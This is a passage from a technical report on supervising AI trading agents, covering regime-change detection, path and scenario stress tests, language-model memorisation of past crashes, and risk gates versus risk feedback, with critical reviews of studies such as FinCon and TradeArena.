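False alarms depend on the setting λ and on the probability at which the operator acts. Suppose volatility is 1 per cent before a change and 2 per cent after it, and the index moves by 3 per cent on each of three successive days. The probability of a change within those three days is about 73 per cent if λ is 1,260 days and about 93 per cent if λ is 250 days.

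A hidden Markov model suits recurring regimes. Adams and MacKay's method doesn't require the new regime to resemble an old one, so it is better suited to one-off changes.

### The limit on speed

Lorden proved in 1971 that no detector can escape a minimum delay. When false alarms are rare, the limit is approximately

average delay = ln(average time between false alarms) / information per observation

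The delay here is Lorden's worst case, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes as the maximum over every possible date of the change and every possible history before it. The information per observation is the average of ln[p₁(x)/p₀(x)] after the new regime begins, which is how much an average day adds to the CUSUM score before the floor at zero is applied. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the same theory to errors in chatbot text, describes the limit as the time needed to gather enough evidence at that rate. CUSUM reaches the limit as false alarms become extremely rare.

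If daily returns follow a normal distribution, a shift of δ standard deviations in their average gives δ²/2 units of information a day. If volatility is multiplied by r instead, the daily information is (r² − 1 − ln r²)/2. Allowing one false alarm in five years, or 1,260 trading days, makes the numerator in the formula for detection delay ln 1,260, or about 7.1.

| Change | Information per day | Delay from the formula, in trading days |
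|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio falls from +1 to -1 | 0.008 | 900 |
| Volatility rises by half | 0.22 | 33 |
| Correlation among ten strategies rises from 0.2 to 0.6 | 1.1 | 7 |
| Volatility doubles | 0.81 | 9 |
| Volatility triples | 2.9 | 3 |

The 900-day figure is too pessimistic for this rate of false alarms. Lorden's formula is accurate only when the time between false alarms is very long compared with the time needed to gather evidence, and five years (1,260 trading days) isn't long enough when each day adds 0.008 units. For small, steady changes, the standard CUSUM formulas give an average time between false alarms of (eʰ − h − 1)/I and a delay of (e⁻ʰ + h − 1)/I, where h is the threshold and I is the information per day. An average of 1,260 days between false alarms gives a threshold of 2.6 and a delay of about 210 trading days, or ten months. (The 760 days in the earlier two-strategy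 example left much less room for error.) The figures for a doubling or tripling of volatility need less correction because the evidence arrives much faster.

Even an average delay of ten months is expensive. If the example account's Sharpe ratio fell to -1 while volatility stayed at 20 per cent, the account would trail government bills by an average of about $170,000 by the time the alarm sounded.

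Real returns also produce more false alarms than these formulas predict, because extreme days are more common than a normal distribution implies and tend to cluster. In the CUSUM example, a single 4.6 per cent move is enough to set off the alarm. An operator should therefore run the detector over a long price history and set the threshold based on how many false alarms it gives there.

### What to watch, and what not to delay

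Volatility and correlation deserve the closest attention because changes in them show up within days. The table's correlation figure assumes that each strategy's volatility is unchanged, so a supervisor could detect the loss of diversification even if no single strategy looked unusual.

Market breadth, the share of companies whose stock prices are rising, is a useful supplement. Suppose five companies make up 30 per cent of an index of 500. If they rise 4 per cent and every other company falls 1 per cent, the index gains 0.5 per cent while 99 per cent of its members lose value. An agent that tracks only the index would miss the widespread fall. On most days, though, breadth mostly moves with the market's return, so it is unlikely to speed up detection much.

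An agent can size positions in inverse proportion to recent volatility without deciding whether the regime has changed, and loss limits shouldn't wait for that decision either. If the example account's volatility doubled to 40 per cent, a typical move over nine days would be about 7.6 per cent, or $76,000, so the account could take a serious loss before even a fast alarm went off. The account's loss limit applies whether the cause is a regime shift, a poor forecast or bad luck, and the review can establish which it was afterwards.

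### Declines without a volatility signal

A market can enter a bear market without becoming more volatile. If it falls by an average of 0.1 per cent a day, it loses 22 per cent in a year. Suppose it previously gained 0.04 per cent a day and its daily volatility stays at 0.7 per cent. A CUSUM test on returns, set to give one false alarm in five years, would take about 120 days on average to detect the change, and prices would have fallen 11 per cent by then.

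An agent's forecasts can also stop working while the market looks normal. Sanderink tested a model that ranks up to 100 AI-linked American companies by expected return over the next 20 trading days. The median correlation between predicted and actual rankings fell from 0.091 in 2016 to 2023 to 0.017 in January 2024 to February 2025. At a 90-day horizon, the model also failed in 2021.

Sanderink describes the failures of 2021 and 2024 as silent, meaning that volatility gave no warning, but the paper's own figures conflict with this. Its comparison of eight market periods lists the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by option prices, at around the 95th percentile of its past year during both episodes. It also lists an average at the 97th percentile for the first half of 2023, when the VIX fell from about 22 to below 14. The percentiles may be wrong, which would also undermine the finding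 that a rule based on the VIX gave false alarms in three of the eight periods.

Sanderink proves that if the relationship between a model's inputs and the outcomes changes while the inputs look the same, a monitor based only on the inputs or on the model's predicted errors can't detect the change better than chance. For example, cheap shares that used to rise may start to fall while the list of cheap shares looks the same. An agent's stated confidence therefore can't replace checking its forecasts against outcomes.

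That check is slow, because a 20-day forecast takes 20 days to complete. Sanderink shortens the wait by comparing each day's ranking with returns over the first five days and applying a CUSUM test. This test caught 10 of 21 failures that had no prior change in the inputs, while a monitor that waited for completed forecasts caught five. When both caught a failure, the CUSUM test typically did so 25 trading days earlier. Its false-alarm rate was about 10 per cent, far higher than one alarm in five years.

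Sanderink also tested a rule that stops trading when a score based mainly on the accuracy of completed forecasts falls too low. The rule kept the strategy out of the market on 47 per cent of days. It cut the Sharpe ratio from 2.73 to 1.93 and left the maximum drawdown between March and July 2024 unchanged at 7.4 per cent. The score was a good guide to forecasts that had just been completed but barely better than chance for those made that day.

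### Spikes that reverse and regimes seen in hindsight

A volatility alarm does not indicate direction, so in the CUSUM example a 5 per cent rise triggers it just as a 5 per cent fall does. The market may also rebound, as it did after April 2025, so an alarm is a better reason to reduce positions than to sell them all or go short. The operator could restore the positions once the score returns to zero, which takes about 15 quiet days after a single 5 per cent daily move.

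Hindsight can make a detector look much faster than it is. Software for hidden Markov models usually offers both filtered probabilities, which use returns up to the day in question, and smoothed probabilities, which also use all later returns. A chart of smoothed probabilities may show the regime changing on the day the market peaked, but it relies on returns that weren't available that day.

Filtered probabilities also depend on later data if the operator estimated the model on the full sample. For example, a model fitted to data from 2000 to 2024 classifies a day in 2007 using parameters that reflect the volatility of 2008 and 2020. Even a simple split at the median volatility has this flaw if the median includes later years. A fair test re-estimates every setting using only earlier data, moves forward one day at a time and records each alarm as it occurs. Labels such as "bear market",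 which analysts assign afterwards, can be used to score the alarms but must never be inputs to the detector.

Choosing the assets with hindsight also distorts results. Sanderink used knowledge from after 2022 to compile a list of AI-linked companies but applied the list to the whole period from 2016, which probably inflates the Sharpe ratios both with and without the stopping rule.

### Language models as regime detectors

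A language model might recognise a shift in policy or sentiment from text before prices show it. *Enhancing Regime Shift Detection Using Unstructured Data* (2026) tests this idea on the US government bond market. A language model reads the minutes of the Federal Reserve's policy meetings and proposes dates for regime shifts, and a statistical test checks each date against 14 financial and economic series. In a second channel, a statistical detector proposes dates and a language model checks them against the text.

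The best version had an F1 score of 0.82 against a list of known shifts in monetary policy. (The F1 score combines the share of proposed dates that were right with the share of actual shifts found, and 1 is perfect.) The most common delay was zero days. But the Federal Reserve minutes run from 2010 to 2024, and the model may have learned the dates of policy changes from later accounts. The Federal Reserve also publishes its minutes three weeks after each meeting, so a detector that dates them by the meeting would appear three weeks faster than it could be in practice.

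*Inferring Latent Market Forces* (2025) disguises 2024 options data to try to prevent recall. The model had to recognise when dealers would have to trade in the same direction as the market, which amplifies price moves, and it succeeded in 71.5 per cent of cases. But dealers were in this position throughout the sample, so a program that gave that answer every day would always have been right, and the test never required the model to notice a change.

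Models trained directly on market data may hold useful information about the market regime, although the evidence comes from simulations. *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?* (2026) examined a model trained on artificial order books. A simple calculation on the model's internal activity recovered the simulated market's settings from 512 messages, more accurately than a standard statistical estimate. However, a real shift may not resemble anything in the simulations used for training.

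Most recent systems that forecast share prices with language models have no explicit way of handling regimes, according to *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026). In Market Regime Council, Pei and colleagues calculate the regime score outside the language models, so an operator can test it like any other detector. A language model used to detect regimes should be tested on data that begins after its training ended, includes at least one shift, and covers enough quiet months to count false alarms.

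### Do an agent's plans change before a drawdown?

An agent's reasoning could in principle contain a warning sign that prices don't show. Xue claims to have found such a sign in TradeArena, the test environment from the 51-share experiment. The main analysis uses eight runs of language-model agents, most or all of which made 52 weekly decisions on the S&P 500, Bitcoin and Ether.

Xue converted each week's plan, including the agent's reasons, risk notes and target weights, into a list of numbers representing its content. Across 80 chosen low points, plans from the four weeks before the low (the pre-drawdown period) differed from those in normal weeks and were less varied. Variety was measured by effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the plans differ. Effective rank fell before 97.5 per cent of the low points under one method of converting the text and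 before 85 per cent under another. The agents' vocabulary was about as varied as before, so repetition of words doesn't explain the result.

An operator could not have used this signal at the time. For the largest drawdown in each run, the anchor is the lowest point, which nobody can identify until prices have recovered. The agent is often already losing money in the four weeks before that point. Because its prompt includes the account's value and recent trading problems, its plans may have changed in response to the losses, in which case the account balance would have given the same warning.

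The 80 anchors also provide much less evidence than a sample of 80 normally would. Xue gives no rule for choosing them. Ten anchors and the four weeks before each would fill 50 weeks of a 52-week run if they didn't overlap, leaving only two normal weeks for comparison. If they do overlap, the same plans are counted several times.

The accuracy figures may be inflated. For the largest drawdowns, Xue averaged the plans in each period and assigned every week to the closer average. This separated normal from pre-drawdown weeks with 76 to 91 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. But the pre-drawdown average contains only four weeks, so each of those weeks makes up a quarter of the average it has to match. Unless the calculation leaves out the week it is classifying, it would classify even lists of 64 random numbers correctly almost every time. Xue reports no test on weeks held back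 from the analysis and no false-alarm rate.

Some of the supporting results can't be right under the usual definition of effective rank. Two other methods of converting the text gave average falls in effective rank of 59 to 280, which is impossible because 52 plans can't vary in more than 52 independent directions. When agents returned only target weights, without reasons, the contraction appeared for GPT-5.5 and slightly for Claude Opus 4.7, but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Xue acknowledges that the results don't establish a reliable way to predict failures.

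An operator who keeps the agent's plans could test the idea properly with little effort. The operator would use the first few months of plans as a baseline, set an alarm threshold before looking at later results, and then score each new plan using only earlier ones. The alarm would be worth using only if it came before the account's losses and produced fewer false alarms than a volatility detector with the same average delay.

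## Testing the agent against scenarios before and during trading

A regime detector can react only after the market has begun to change, but an operator can test in advance how an agent is likely to respond. "Scenario analysis" can refer to either of two tests. One revalues the current portfolio under a shock, such as a sudden 20 per cent fall in share prices. This takes seconds and shows what today's positions could lose, but not how the agent would trade as prices fell. The other runs the agent through a series of simulated days and records what it buys and sells, so it can reveal an agent that keeps buying throughout a decline.

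Suppose a $1 million account is half in shares and half in cash, and its owner won't accept a loss of more than 20 per cent. Share prices then fall 5 per cent a week for six weeks, or about 26 per cent in all. If the test assumes the holdings don't change, the account loses 13 per cent and passes. But if the agent treats each fall as a bargain and buys another $100,000 of shares at the end of each week until its cash runs out, the account loses just over 20 per cent and fails.

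| End of week | Exposure if the agent holds | Exposure if it buys | Loss if it holds | Loss if it buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 59% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 47% | 68% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 46% | 78% | 7.1% | 8.6% |
| 4 | 45% | 89% | 9.3% | 12.2% |
| 5 | 44% | 100% | 11.3% | 16.1% |
| 6 | 42% | 100% | 13.2% | 20.3% |

The buying agent breaks the loss limit in the sixth week. It would have broken an exposure limit of 70 per cent in the third week, when its loss was still below 9 per cent. A path test should therefore record exposure at every step as well as the final loss.

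Regulators use "stress test" in another sense. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms to test each year that their trading systems and controls can withstand heavier order flow or market stress. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's securities regulator, says that systems should be able to process twice the highest volume of the previous six months. A firm could pass this volume test with an agent that keeps buying as prices fall. ESMA lists scenario analysis as a separate requirement, so a supervisor told that an agent has passed its stress test should ask which test it passed.

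### How to run a path test

1. Write down the limits before the first run: the largest exposure, the largest single position, the lowest effective number of bets and the largest loss.
2. Choose the paths, and keep some that the agent's developers never see.
3. Copy the agent's current instructions, memory and positions. Replace its live data with the simulated data, and cut off web search and any other tool that would show it real prices.
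4. Move forward one decision at a time. At each step, record the orders the agent proposes, the orders that get past the risk gate, and the resulting exposure, concentration and loss.
5. Repeat each path many times, and compare the worst run as well as the average with the limits.

Repeating each scenario matters because a language model can make different choices in identical situations, as the replays by DX Research Group showed. Even if an agent stays within its limits in 20 independent runs, the true rate of breaches could be as high as 14 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). With 60 runs and no breaches, the upper bound falls to about 5 per cent.

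Running an agent repeatedly on one market path gives evidence about that path only. In a separate TradeArena test, Xue generated 120 artificial markets, ranging from calm to crisis, and ran the same set of comparisons in each. The analysis counts each market as one observation because decisions within a market depend on each other. An agent that makes 50 decisions in each of the 120 markets therefore gives the operator 120 observations, not 6,000.

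The simulated news must also arrive at the right time. If a headline appears a few hours early, an agent can seem to have sold ahead of a crash. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) describes a benchmark that releases each headline at the minute it was published and replays every run to check that no later information affected a decision.

### Shocks to today's portfolio

Revaluation is quick enough to do every day, and it should cover shocks to correlations as well as prices. Suppose an account has five equal positions, each with an annual volatility of 40 per cent. If every pair has a correlation of 0.3, the account's volatility is 40 × √((1 + 4 × 0.3)/5), or about 27 per cent. If the correlations rise to 0.9, it is about 38 per cent. On a $1 million account, a typical daily move grows from about $17,000 to $24,000.

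A reverse stress test starts with the loss and works back to its cause. *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (2026) describes the aim as finding, among the combinations of market moves that would produce the loss, the one that best fits the historical relationships between those moves. If the example account has a loss limit of 20 per cent and a beta of 1.3, a market fall of about 15 per cent (20 ÷ 1.3) would reach the limit.

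That calculation assumes the market causes the whole loss. The usual method, according to *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026), is to find the most likely scenario for a loss of the chosen size. If returns are normally distributed, that scenario divides the loss among its sources in proportion to their shares of the variance. The market contributes 95 per cent of the example account's variance, so the most likely way to lose 20 per cent is to lose 19 per cent from a 14.6 per cent market fall and 1 per cent from everything else. For an account with a lower beta, the same method would point to other causes that the supervisor may not have considered.

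### Four episodes to include

The losses of quantitative funds in August 2007 can serve as a scenario for testing an agent's exposure to crowding, the danger that many investors hold similar positions and sell them at the same time. In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) simulated a strategy that bought the previous day's losing American shares each day and shorted an equal value of the winners. It lost 1.16, 2.83 and 2.86 per cent on 7, 8 and 9 August, although the S&P 500 rose on the first two days. On 10 August it gained 5.92 per cent.

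Khandani and Lo suggest that a large fund had to sell a similar portfolio quickly, perhaps to meet demands from its lenders. In a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) date the start of the selling to July. They add that market makers, who normally stand ready to buy and sell, began withdrawing capital on 8 August. They call these explanations speculative because they had no access to the funds' records.

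The episode is a hard test because selling could be as costly as holding. An agent that had borrowed enough to multiply the strategy's returns by four would have lost about 4 per cent over the four days by holding throughout, 10 per cent by halving its positions after 8 August, and 16 per cent by selling everything then. But the agent that held would have been down 27 per cent on the evening of 9 August, when its broker might have closed the account.

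Replaying the momentum crash of 2009 tests how the agent handles a sharp reversal. A momentum strategy buys shares that have recently done well and shorts those that have done badly. In *Momentum Crashes*, Daniel and Moskowitz (2014) ranked American shares by their returns over the previous year, excluding the latest month. Between March and May 2009, the top tenth gained 8 per cent, the bottom tenth gained 163 per cent, and the market gained 26 per cent. The strategy lost 42 per cent in March and 46 per cent in April.

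The momentum strategy lost so much because it had become an unintended bet against the market. After a long fall, the worst performers are mostly high-beta shares and the best are mostly low-beta ones. Daniel and Moskowitz found that the losers' beta can then rise above 3, while the winners' can drop below 0.5. An agent that turned defensive late in a bear market could end up with much the same bet. These crashes last for months, so a path test gives the agent time to change course.

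In the same study, a hedge based on betas from the following two months, which traders could not have known at the time, appeared to avoid the momentum crash of the 1930s. A hedge based on past betas did worse than no hedge. The agent's tools, such as a regime detector, must therefore use only data from before the simulated decision.

Replaying the March 2020 crash tests how quickly the agent reacts. The S&P 500 fell 34 per cent in 23 trading days. A volatility detector with an average delay of nine days would have taken more than a third of that time to respond, and an agent that reviewed its positions once a week would have had only four or five chances to act. Exchanges also halted trading on four days in March 2020, so the simulation should sometimes reject or delay the agent's orders.

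The 2022 decline tests how an agent handles a long fall in the market. The S&P 500 fell 25 per cent over 195 trading days, from January to October, despite rising 17 per cent between mid-June and mid-August. Switching to bonds would not have helped, because they also fell that year.

| Episode | What it tests | Behaviour that should count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | Crowding | Adds to positions that are losing money for no reason the agent can identify |
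| Spring 2009 | Sharp reversal | Stays short for weeks while the market rises |
| March 2020 | Speed | Still has full exposure after two weeks |
| 2022 | Duration | Returns to full exposure in every rally |

An operator should add new crises to this set as they occur. *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, examined ten trading firms. Some tested their algorithms on invented scenarios, some on historical periods of stress, and some on both. The FCA criticises firms that tested too narrow a range of conditions and praises those that quickly added each new period of stress to their test data.

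### When the model recognises the crash

Historical price paths work well for testing fixed rules, which contain no information about how an episode ended. They are less reliable for testing language models, whose memory of past prices also distorts backtests. A model that has memorized the 2020 recovery may pass by buying near the low, yet fail in an unfamiliar crash. A reinforcement-learning policy has a similar advantage if its training data included the episode being tested.

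Telling a language model to ignore later events does not reliably stop it from using what it knows about them. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites an experiment by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which models often reproduced past economic and financial figures almost exactly. Neither hiding identities nor telling the models to respect historical dates prevented this.

Hiding names and dates may still help if done thoroughly. One remedy tested in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) replaces the company's ticker symbol, but the example prompt still gives the date. A model can infer from a date in March 2020 that a crash is under way, even without the company's name. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) uses a stricter procedure. It replaces names, places, products, dates and numbers, asks a model to identify the company and, if the model succeeds, rewrites the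 text and tests it again. But removing numbers may also remove information the agent needs to make a sensible decision.

Studies differ widely on how well disguises work. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), ten leading models tried to identify the company and date behind 200 samples of disguised share data. The best model included the right company among its five guesses 10.2 per cent of the time. No model identified both the company and the date, to within seven trading days, in more than 1.5 per cent of cases. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), commercial models identified the company behind disguised news in 62 to 74 per cent of cases, against a baseline of 28 per cent. News is hard to disguise because a drug approval or a store count can point to a single company.

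Neither result shows whether a disguised crash is safe to use. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* reports evidence that recognising companies did not drive the models' trading signal, so its high rate may exaggerate the problem. The low rate in *From Knowing to Doing* may understate the problem, since a 34 per cent fall in 23 days is more distinctive than an ordinary month. An operator can check by giving the agent's model the disguised path and asking which period it comes from. Xu and colleagues point out that every reused period needs to be checked again for each new model version.

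### Altered and invented markets

Altering historical data can expose an agent's reliance on memory. *Profit Mirage* (2025) changes the prices, market indicators or news in a historical case while preserving properties such as volatility. If the altered evidence supports the opposite decision but the agent doesn't change its own, it may be relying on memory. An operator can run this test on March 2020 by extending the price fall two weeks past the real low. If the agent's purchases still cluster around the real date of the low, memory is a likely reason.

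*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* describes a statistical version of this check. The model is asked to recall only whether a price rose or fell, and the test measures whether its signals predict returns better where its recall is stronger. This requires many forecasts, so it suits an agent with a long backtest better than one with a few crash scenarios.

An agent can't remember the outcome of a fully synthetic price path, because the events in it never happened. *time2time* (2025) gives a simple method that adds an average drift, a random move and an occasional jump to get each day's return. Raising a single severity setting increases volatility, makes the drift more negative and makes downward jumps larger or more frequent. With a drift of -0.3 per cent a day, a daily volatility of 3 per cent and a 2 per cent daily chance of a further 5 per cent drop, a typical path loses about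 21 per cent in 60 days. But about one path in six ends higher than it started, so the operator needs to check that each path meant to simulate a crash contains one.

That recipe produces one price series at a time, so it can't test concentration. To test whether an agent notices that its positions have become one bet, the simulation needs many assets with a shared market component, which should account for a growing share of their movement during the crash. The operator can then see whether the agent reduces its total exposure or only swaps one falling asset for another.

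Tests of language-model agents also need news for the agents to read. *To Trade or Not to Trade* (2025) pairs synthetic prices with invented stories about events such as cyberattacks and policy announcements, written to fit recent price moves. Every large move may therefore come with a plausible explanation. The funds that lost money on 7 August 2007 had no such explanation, so some simulated price paths should include losses without any news.

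Synthetic markets also let the operator compare an asset's price with its true value, which nobody knows in a real market. This matters because buying during a fall can be sensible if the price is below that value. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) generates both a hidden true value and a visible price that can drift away from it. In one scenario, the price rises far above the true value on heavy trading. Another tests whether the agent keeps to its assigned mandate in a flat market with no useful signals.

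A replay of historical prices can't react to the agent's orders or show what would have happened without a particular cause. *CrashGym* (2026) can repeat the same simulated crash with each amplifying mechanism switched on or off, and compare the outcomes of different interventions. It prioritizes this control over maximum realism, so its results are more useful for comparing agents than for estimating dollar losses.

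Other researchers use artificial crashes to train agents, which makes it important to keep the training and test paths separate:

- The system in *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (Xia, 2026) generates markets from economic indicators. During training, a second agent changes those indicators to make trading harder for the first. The paper reports higher profits and better risk management in extreme events such as the COVID pandemic.
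- *Diffusion-Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Robust Portfolio Optimization under Stress Scenarios* (2025) trains a policy on generated crashes of a chosen intensity. It names the tariff crisis of 2025 as the kind of surprise the policy can handle, but also lists 2025 among the periods whose patterns it used. Success in that crisis would therefore be weak evidence that the policy can handle a new one.

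Language models can write scenarios too, but an operator shouldn't let them decide how severe a scenario is. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (Soleimani, 2025) analysed 2,420 economic scenarios from two families of models and found that prompt wording explained more of the variation in severity than any other factor. When Soleimani removed the suggested ranges, one model's recessions became 1.6 percentage points milder. The paper recommends setting the severity first and using the model to supply the story and the effects on each industry.

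Historical and invented price paths are most useful together. If an agent does well in a replay of March 2020 but badly in invented crashes of the same speed and depth, it probably did well partly because it had memorized what happened. If it does badly in both, the operator can reduce its limits without first settling whether the invented crashes are realistic.

### What no scenario can show

Scenario tests cover only the shocks that somebody thought of. In 2007, the obvious past crisis for quantitative funds to test against was August 1998, when Russia defaulted and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management suffered extreme losses. According to Khandani and Lo, the strategy that lost almost 7 per cent in three days in 2007 showed no sign of stress in August 1998. A fund that tested the strategy against the 1998 crisis would have been reassured.

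Reverse stress testing reduces this problem because it starts with the loss, but it can find only causes that its model includes. If a fund has a beta of zero and the model includes only the share market, no market fall will produce a 20 per cent loss. The operator should then add a scenario in which the fund's own positions move against it for no stated reason.

The operator also can't reliably estimate how likely a scenario is. Suppose monthly market returns are normally distributed around zero. A fall of 15.4 per cent, enough to take the example account to its loss limit, would happen in about one month in 5,000 if market volatility is 15 per cent a year, and in about one month in 26 if it is 30 per cent. The estimate depends almost entirely on the market's future regime, which the operator doesn't know.

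### Turning a result into a limit

A failed test should lead to a change in a limit enforced on the agent. Suppose the owner of the example account wants to lose no more than 20 per cent in a repeat of March 2020. The account's beta can then be at most 20 divided by 34, or 0.59. With the present strategies, this means cutting exposure from 100 to about 45 per cent of capital and holding the rest in cash. The operator should enter that figure in the risk gate and run the test again.

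The agent that kept buying as prices fell needs a different remedy, because its starting exposure was only 50 per cent. If the risk gate blocks any purchase that would take exposure above 60 per cent, only the first purchase goes through, and the loss after six weeks falls from 20.3 to 15.5 per cent, which is within the owner's limit. Asking the agent to be more careful might have a similar effect, but the operator would need many more runs to find out.

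The loss limit must be based on what the owner can afford to lose. International banking standards published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) likewise tie the objectives of a bank's stress tests to its risk appetite, the amount of risk it is willing to take. An operator who sets the limit after seeing the results can easily choose one that the agent has already passed. When an agent fails, a named person should have to lower its limits, change the agent and repeat the test, or accept the larger loss in writing. A pass is a poor reason to raise the limits, because the next shock may not be among the scenarios tested.

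Test results also go out of date. ESMA expects firms to retest after any material change, such as retraining a machine-learning component, and warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to an untested material change. For a language-model agent, a new model version or a rewritten prompt should count as material, since either could change how the agent responds to a fall in prices. The operator should also repeat the tests on a fixed schedule, because the agent's memory and positions change even when its software doesn't.

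## Reporting risk back to the agent and enforcing limits outside it

An operator can apply a limit to a trading agent in two ways. Risk feedback adds a report to the agent's input before its next decision, listing limits hit, orders cut and losses taken. The agent may or may not trade differently as a result. A risk gate cuts or blocks any order that breaks a limit, whatever reasons the agent gives for it.

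Suppose a $1 million account may hold at most 25 per cent of its capital in shares and already holds $200,000. The agent orders another $150,000. The gate adds this order to the existing position and any orders still waiting at the broker, which comes to $350,000, and passes on an order for only $50,000. If the operator also uses feedback, the agent's next prompt includes the $100,000 cut and the reason for it. With feedback alone, the whole order would reach the broker, and the agent would receive the report only after the account had broken the limit.

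A limit enforced outside the agent can't improve the agent's forecasts. If the agent keeps proposing the same oversized bet, the account stays at the maximum allowed position. Risk feedback could in principle lead the agent to propose a better portfolio, but its effect depends on the model and has to be measured.

### FinCon's warnings and written beliefs

*FinCon* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of risk feedback. It is a system of language-model agents organised like an investment firm. Seven kinds of analyst agent summarise news, company reports, recordings of earnings calls and price data. A manager agent reads the summaries and makes all decisions to buy, hold or sell, where selling can mean going short.

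FinCon gives the manager feedback on two timescales. Each day, the system calculates the account's conditional value at risk (CVaR), defined here as the average of the worst 1 per cent of daily results. If it suddenly worsens, the manager receives a warning and is supposed to trade cautiously that day. The slower feedback occurs only in training, when FinCon trades the same nine months of 2022 four times. After each pass, a language model compares it with the previous one, identifies which ideas led to profits and losses, and rewrites the investment beliefs in the agents' prompts. For Alphabet shares, the overlap in trading decisions between successive passes rose from 47 to 82 per cent, which suggests the beliefs were settling.

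The beliefs stay fixed once testing begins, and only the daily warning continues. If the market changes after that, FinCon can't revise its beliefs unless the operator retrains it.

The daily warning can also miss a long run of small losses. Eight months contain about 170 trading days, so the worst 1 per cent is one or two days. Suppose an account loses 4 per cent on one day and then 0.5 per cent a day for the next 60 days. It loses a further 26 per cent, but if CVaR covers the whole period, it hardly changes after the first day because none of the later losses is among the worst. FinCon also has the manager write a reflection after any losing day, which may help but doesn't itself reduce the position.

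Yu and colleagues tested the system from October 2022 to June 2023, removing each kind of feedback in turn. The table gives the Sharpe ratio followed by the maximum drawdown.

| Account | Full system | Without the daily warning | Without belief revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 1.05, 17.5% | -0.01, 27.1% | -0.50, 29.3% |
| NIO, a Chinese carmaker | 0.34, 40.6% | -1.00, 70.2% | 0.16, 55.7% |
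| Tesla, Microsoft and Pfizer | 3.27, 16.2% | 1.14, 17.5% | 1.18, 27.5% |

Both kinds of feedback helped in every comparison, but the evidence is weak. Over eight months, luck alone gives an annualised Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 1.2, which is more than the warning's effect on Alphabet. Risk control is also a poor explanation for the three-share result. The account gained 114 per cent with the warning and 15 per cent without it, but the maximum drawdown differed by only 1.3 percentage points. A few well-timed trades could produce that pattern. Yu and colleagues also state that they reported the setting with the highest return in the test period, which introduces the same bias as picking the best of many backtests.

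A second test covered Tesla from April to October 2022, when the shares lost about 43 per cent. FinCon ended with a gain, but at one point its account was 45 per cent below its peak. The manager still makes the decision after a warning, so a warning can't guarantee a maximum loss.

Later evidence is another reason for caution. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the six-month gain on Microsoft reported in the FinMem paper, of which Yu was also first author. In the FinCon comparison, FinMem lost about 20 per cent on Microsoft over a period that includes the same six months. Results for agents of this type evidently depend heavily on the set-up. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) rated FinCon and 14 other published designs on four measures of robustness to market stress, and FinCon earned no credit on any of them. Its public code repository was only a placeholder,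 so outsiders could not use it to check the risk controls.

### A year of decisions with true, false and no reports

Xue's experiment in the TradeArena test environment is more informative because it separates the effect of accurate risk reports from the effect of merely mentioning risk. Five language models each made 52 weekly decisions on the S&P 500, Bitcoin and Ether under three conditions. In the first, the prompt included a true report of recent orders cut or blocked, limits broken, orders the simulated market rejected, trading costs and the account's value, and a summary of up to a year of such events. In the second, the report had the same fields but invented figures. In the third, the prompt had no risk report. The same risk gate was active in all three conditions.

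The last column shows how far the models' target weights still were from the limits in the final quarter of the year. It adds up the gate's changes to the three weights in an average week, as a percentage of the account. Each cell gives the results with true, false and no reports, in that order.

| Model | Return (%) | Maximum drawdown (%) | Changes by the gate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | -23.2, -30.6, -31.2 | 31.7, 38.3, 38.1 | 46, 52, 52 |
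| Kimi K2.5 | -12.5, -27.4, -30.6 | 22.8, 35.6, 38.2 | 60, 57, 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | -16.9, -27.4, -26.6 | 25.5, 35.1, 34.8 | 50, 59, 62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | -30.8, -20.9, -24.6 | 34.4, 29.0, 31.5 | 24, 44, 53 |
| GLM-5 | -30.6, -30.5, -29.4 | 38.3, 38.1, 36.9 | 55, 55, 59 |

GPT-5.5, Kimi and Claude lost less with true reports than with none, and had drawdowns 6 to 15 points smaller. With true reports, Gemini's intentions moved much closer to the limits, but it lost more money. GLM-5 did slightly better without reports. All 15 runs lost money, while a rule-based agent gained 1.5 per cent over a recent 52-week period in the same markets.

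Each model had only one run per condition, and repeat runs can differ widely. In a later test with true reports, Gemini lost 19.9 per cent, compared with 30.8 per cent in the earlier run. That 11-point gap is larger than the difference between Gemini's results with and without reports, so the table can't show whether reports hurt its performance. Kimi's 18-point improvement is the most impressive result, but it is unknown how much of it would recur in a repeat run.

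Xue also measured what the models did immediately after the gate cut or blocked an order. With true reports, Gemini lowered its average intended exposure from 128 to 80 per cent of the account and hit a limit again at the next decision 61 per cent of the time. The other four models made smaller reductions and hit a limit again 82 to 85 per cent of the time. Kimi lowered its intended exposure in only 49 per cent of cases.

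Even the reductions may have little to do with the reports. The gate intervenes when intended exposure is unusually high, so the next figure would tend to be lower even without a report. Intended exposure also fell over the year in all five runs without reports, and for Gemini and Kimi it fell further without reports than with true ones. Falling account values or a change in the market could explain much of the models' gradual approach to the limits, which Xue treats as evidence of learning.

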